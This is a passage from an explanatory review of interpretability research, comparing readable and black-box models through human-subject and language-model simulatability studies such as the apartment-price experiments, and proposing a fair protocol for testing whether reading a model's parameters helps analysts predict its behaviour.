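Initializing the network from the algorithm improved performance on all three datasets. The strong penalty, which keeps the weights closest to the algorithm, lowered performance by 2.5 to 7.2 percentage points. On the materials dataset, a different network that kept the wave filters fixed and trained other layers around them reached 69.6%.

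This approach preserves an algorithm that the researchers put into the network, so it cannot reveal a new one. The study also does not compare the approach with post-hoc methods. In a direct test, an analyst with good tools would try to explain how the randomly initialised network recognises a texture, then do the same for the network initialised as a known algorithm.

### What people do with readable models

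*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a readable model helps the people who use it, in four experiments with 3,800 participants. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model had either two or eight inputs, and was shown either with its coefficients or as a black box that gave only its prediction. The two-input and eight-input models gave the same rounded predictions for every apartment, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

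The first experiment divided 1,250 participants about evenly among these four groups and a fifth group without a model. After practising on ten apartments, they saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own price estimate. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high.

People who saw the two coefficients were best at guessing the model's predictions, but they did not use the model better. On ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the participants, those who saw the coefficients followed it no more closely than those who saw the eight-input black box. On the two unusual apartments, they were less likely to correct the model's mistakes than participants who did not see coefficients.

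Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload. In the third experiment, participants estimated each price before seeing the model, and those with a clear model caught its mistakes more often than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the researchers told some participants that the apartments were unusual, and the difference between the clear and black-box models essentially disappeared. A later analysis of the first two experiments also supported this explanation, since people who saw all eight coefficients did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices. So the coefficients drew attention away from the apartment itself but were not misleading.

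The people in the black-box groups had no post-hoc explanation, so the study compares readable parameters with no explanation. Its participants were members of the public, and a scientist who spends a month with a model may use its coefficients very differently.

Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested several post-hoc methods in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) by asking people to predict a classifier's output with and without explanations. LIME helped with tabular data, but they found clear benefits in very few cases. Andrew Bell and colleagues compared readable and black-box models directly in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), using two public policy problems. They measured whether people could anticipate a model's output and identify its most important input. Black-box models could be as understandable as readable ones by these measures, and more information about a model sometimes made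 people do worse.

Recent studies often replace the people with language models because, according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), studies with people are hard to scale. They still measure how well a predictor given the explanation can predict the explained model's output on new inputs. The paper warns that a language model that can do the task itself may predict the right answer, which is usually the explained model's answer too, without using the explanation.

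*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) asked two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, to predict how another model's output would change in 60 cases. They were right 53.3% of the time with SHAP scores alone and 57.9% of the time with SHAP scores and a written explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant. The output rose in 28 of the 60 cases, so always answering "higher" would have scored 46.7%, the same as GPT-4o scored with SHAP scores alone. The test included no readable model, so it shows only that this kind of explanation added little for these two language models.

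### A fair protocol

A fair test would train both kinds of model on the same data until they were equally accurate, and repeat this with several random seeds. Without equal accuracy, an explanation might look better only because its model had learned the rule better. If the readable model could not reach the same accuracy, that would also be a finding.

The data should come from a rule that the experimenters know and the analysts do not. The rule could include a trap, such as an input that looks important but has no effect of its own. One team of analysts would study the readable models, and another would study the ordinary networks with the best available tools. Both teams would have the same number of hours and computing budget, and time spent pruning a KAN or naming its curves would count toward those hours.

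The analysts would then predict how the models behave on new kinds of input and after interventions such as fixing one input or switching off a hidden unit. The score should depend on what the trained model does, since it may have learned something other than the planted rule. The analysts must commit to their predictions before running the model on the test cases, or they could score perfectly without understanding the model. A good example of such a prediction is that a sparse language model would close long nested lists with too few brackets.

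None of the existing comparisons meets all these conditions:

| Test | Same data and equal accuracy | Several random seeds | Analysts did not know the answer | Scored by predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knot theory | Roughly | Ten for the MLP's attributions | True for the MLP only | Yes, on new knots |
| Tree converter | Yes, on two simple functions | Results could vary with the seed | No | No, by comparison with the true tree |
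| Pointwise networks | Yes | 30 of each kind | No, the answer set the thresholds | Partly, with masked pictures |
| Apartment prices | Yes, with identical predictions | One model of each size | Yes | Yes, but without interventions |

The tree converter study is the only comparison that clearly puts equal effort into both networks, because the same program analyses each. The apartment study has the best controls, but it did not test a post-hoc method. The table omits the texture and SHAP studies because each tested only one of the two approaches.

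Language models could make the full protocol practical by acting as the analysts, since they can repeat an analysis hundreds of times without retaining anything from earlier attempts. The test would need a control group that gets the same questions without the parameters or any explanation. Otherwise, a high score would not show that reading the parameters had helped; GPT-6 Astra, for example, did not need to see the weights of Liu and Yang's small networks.
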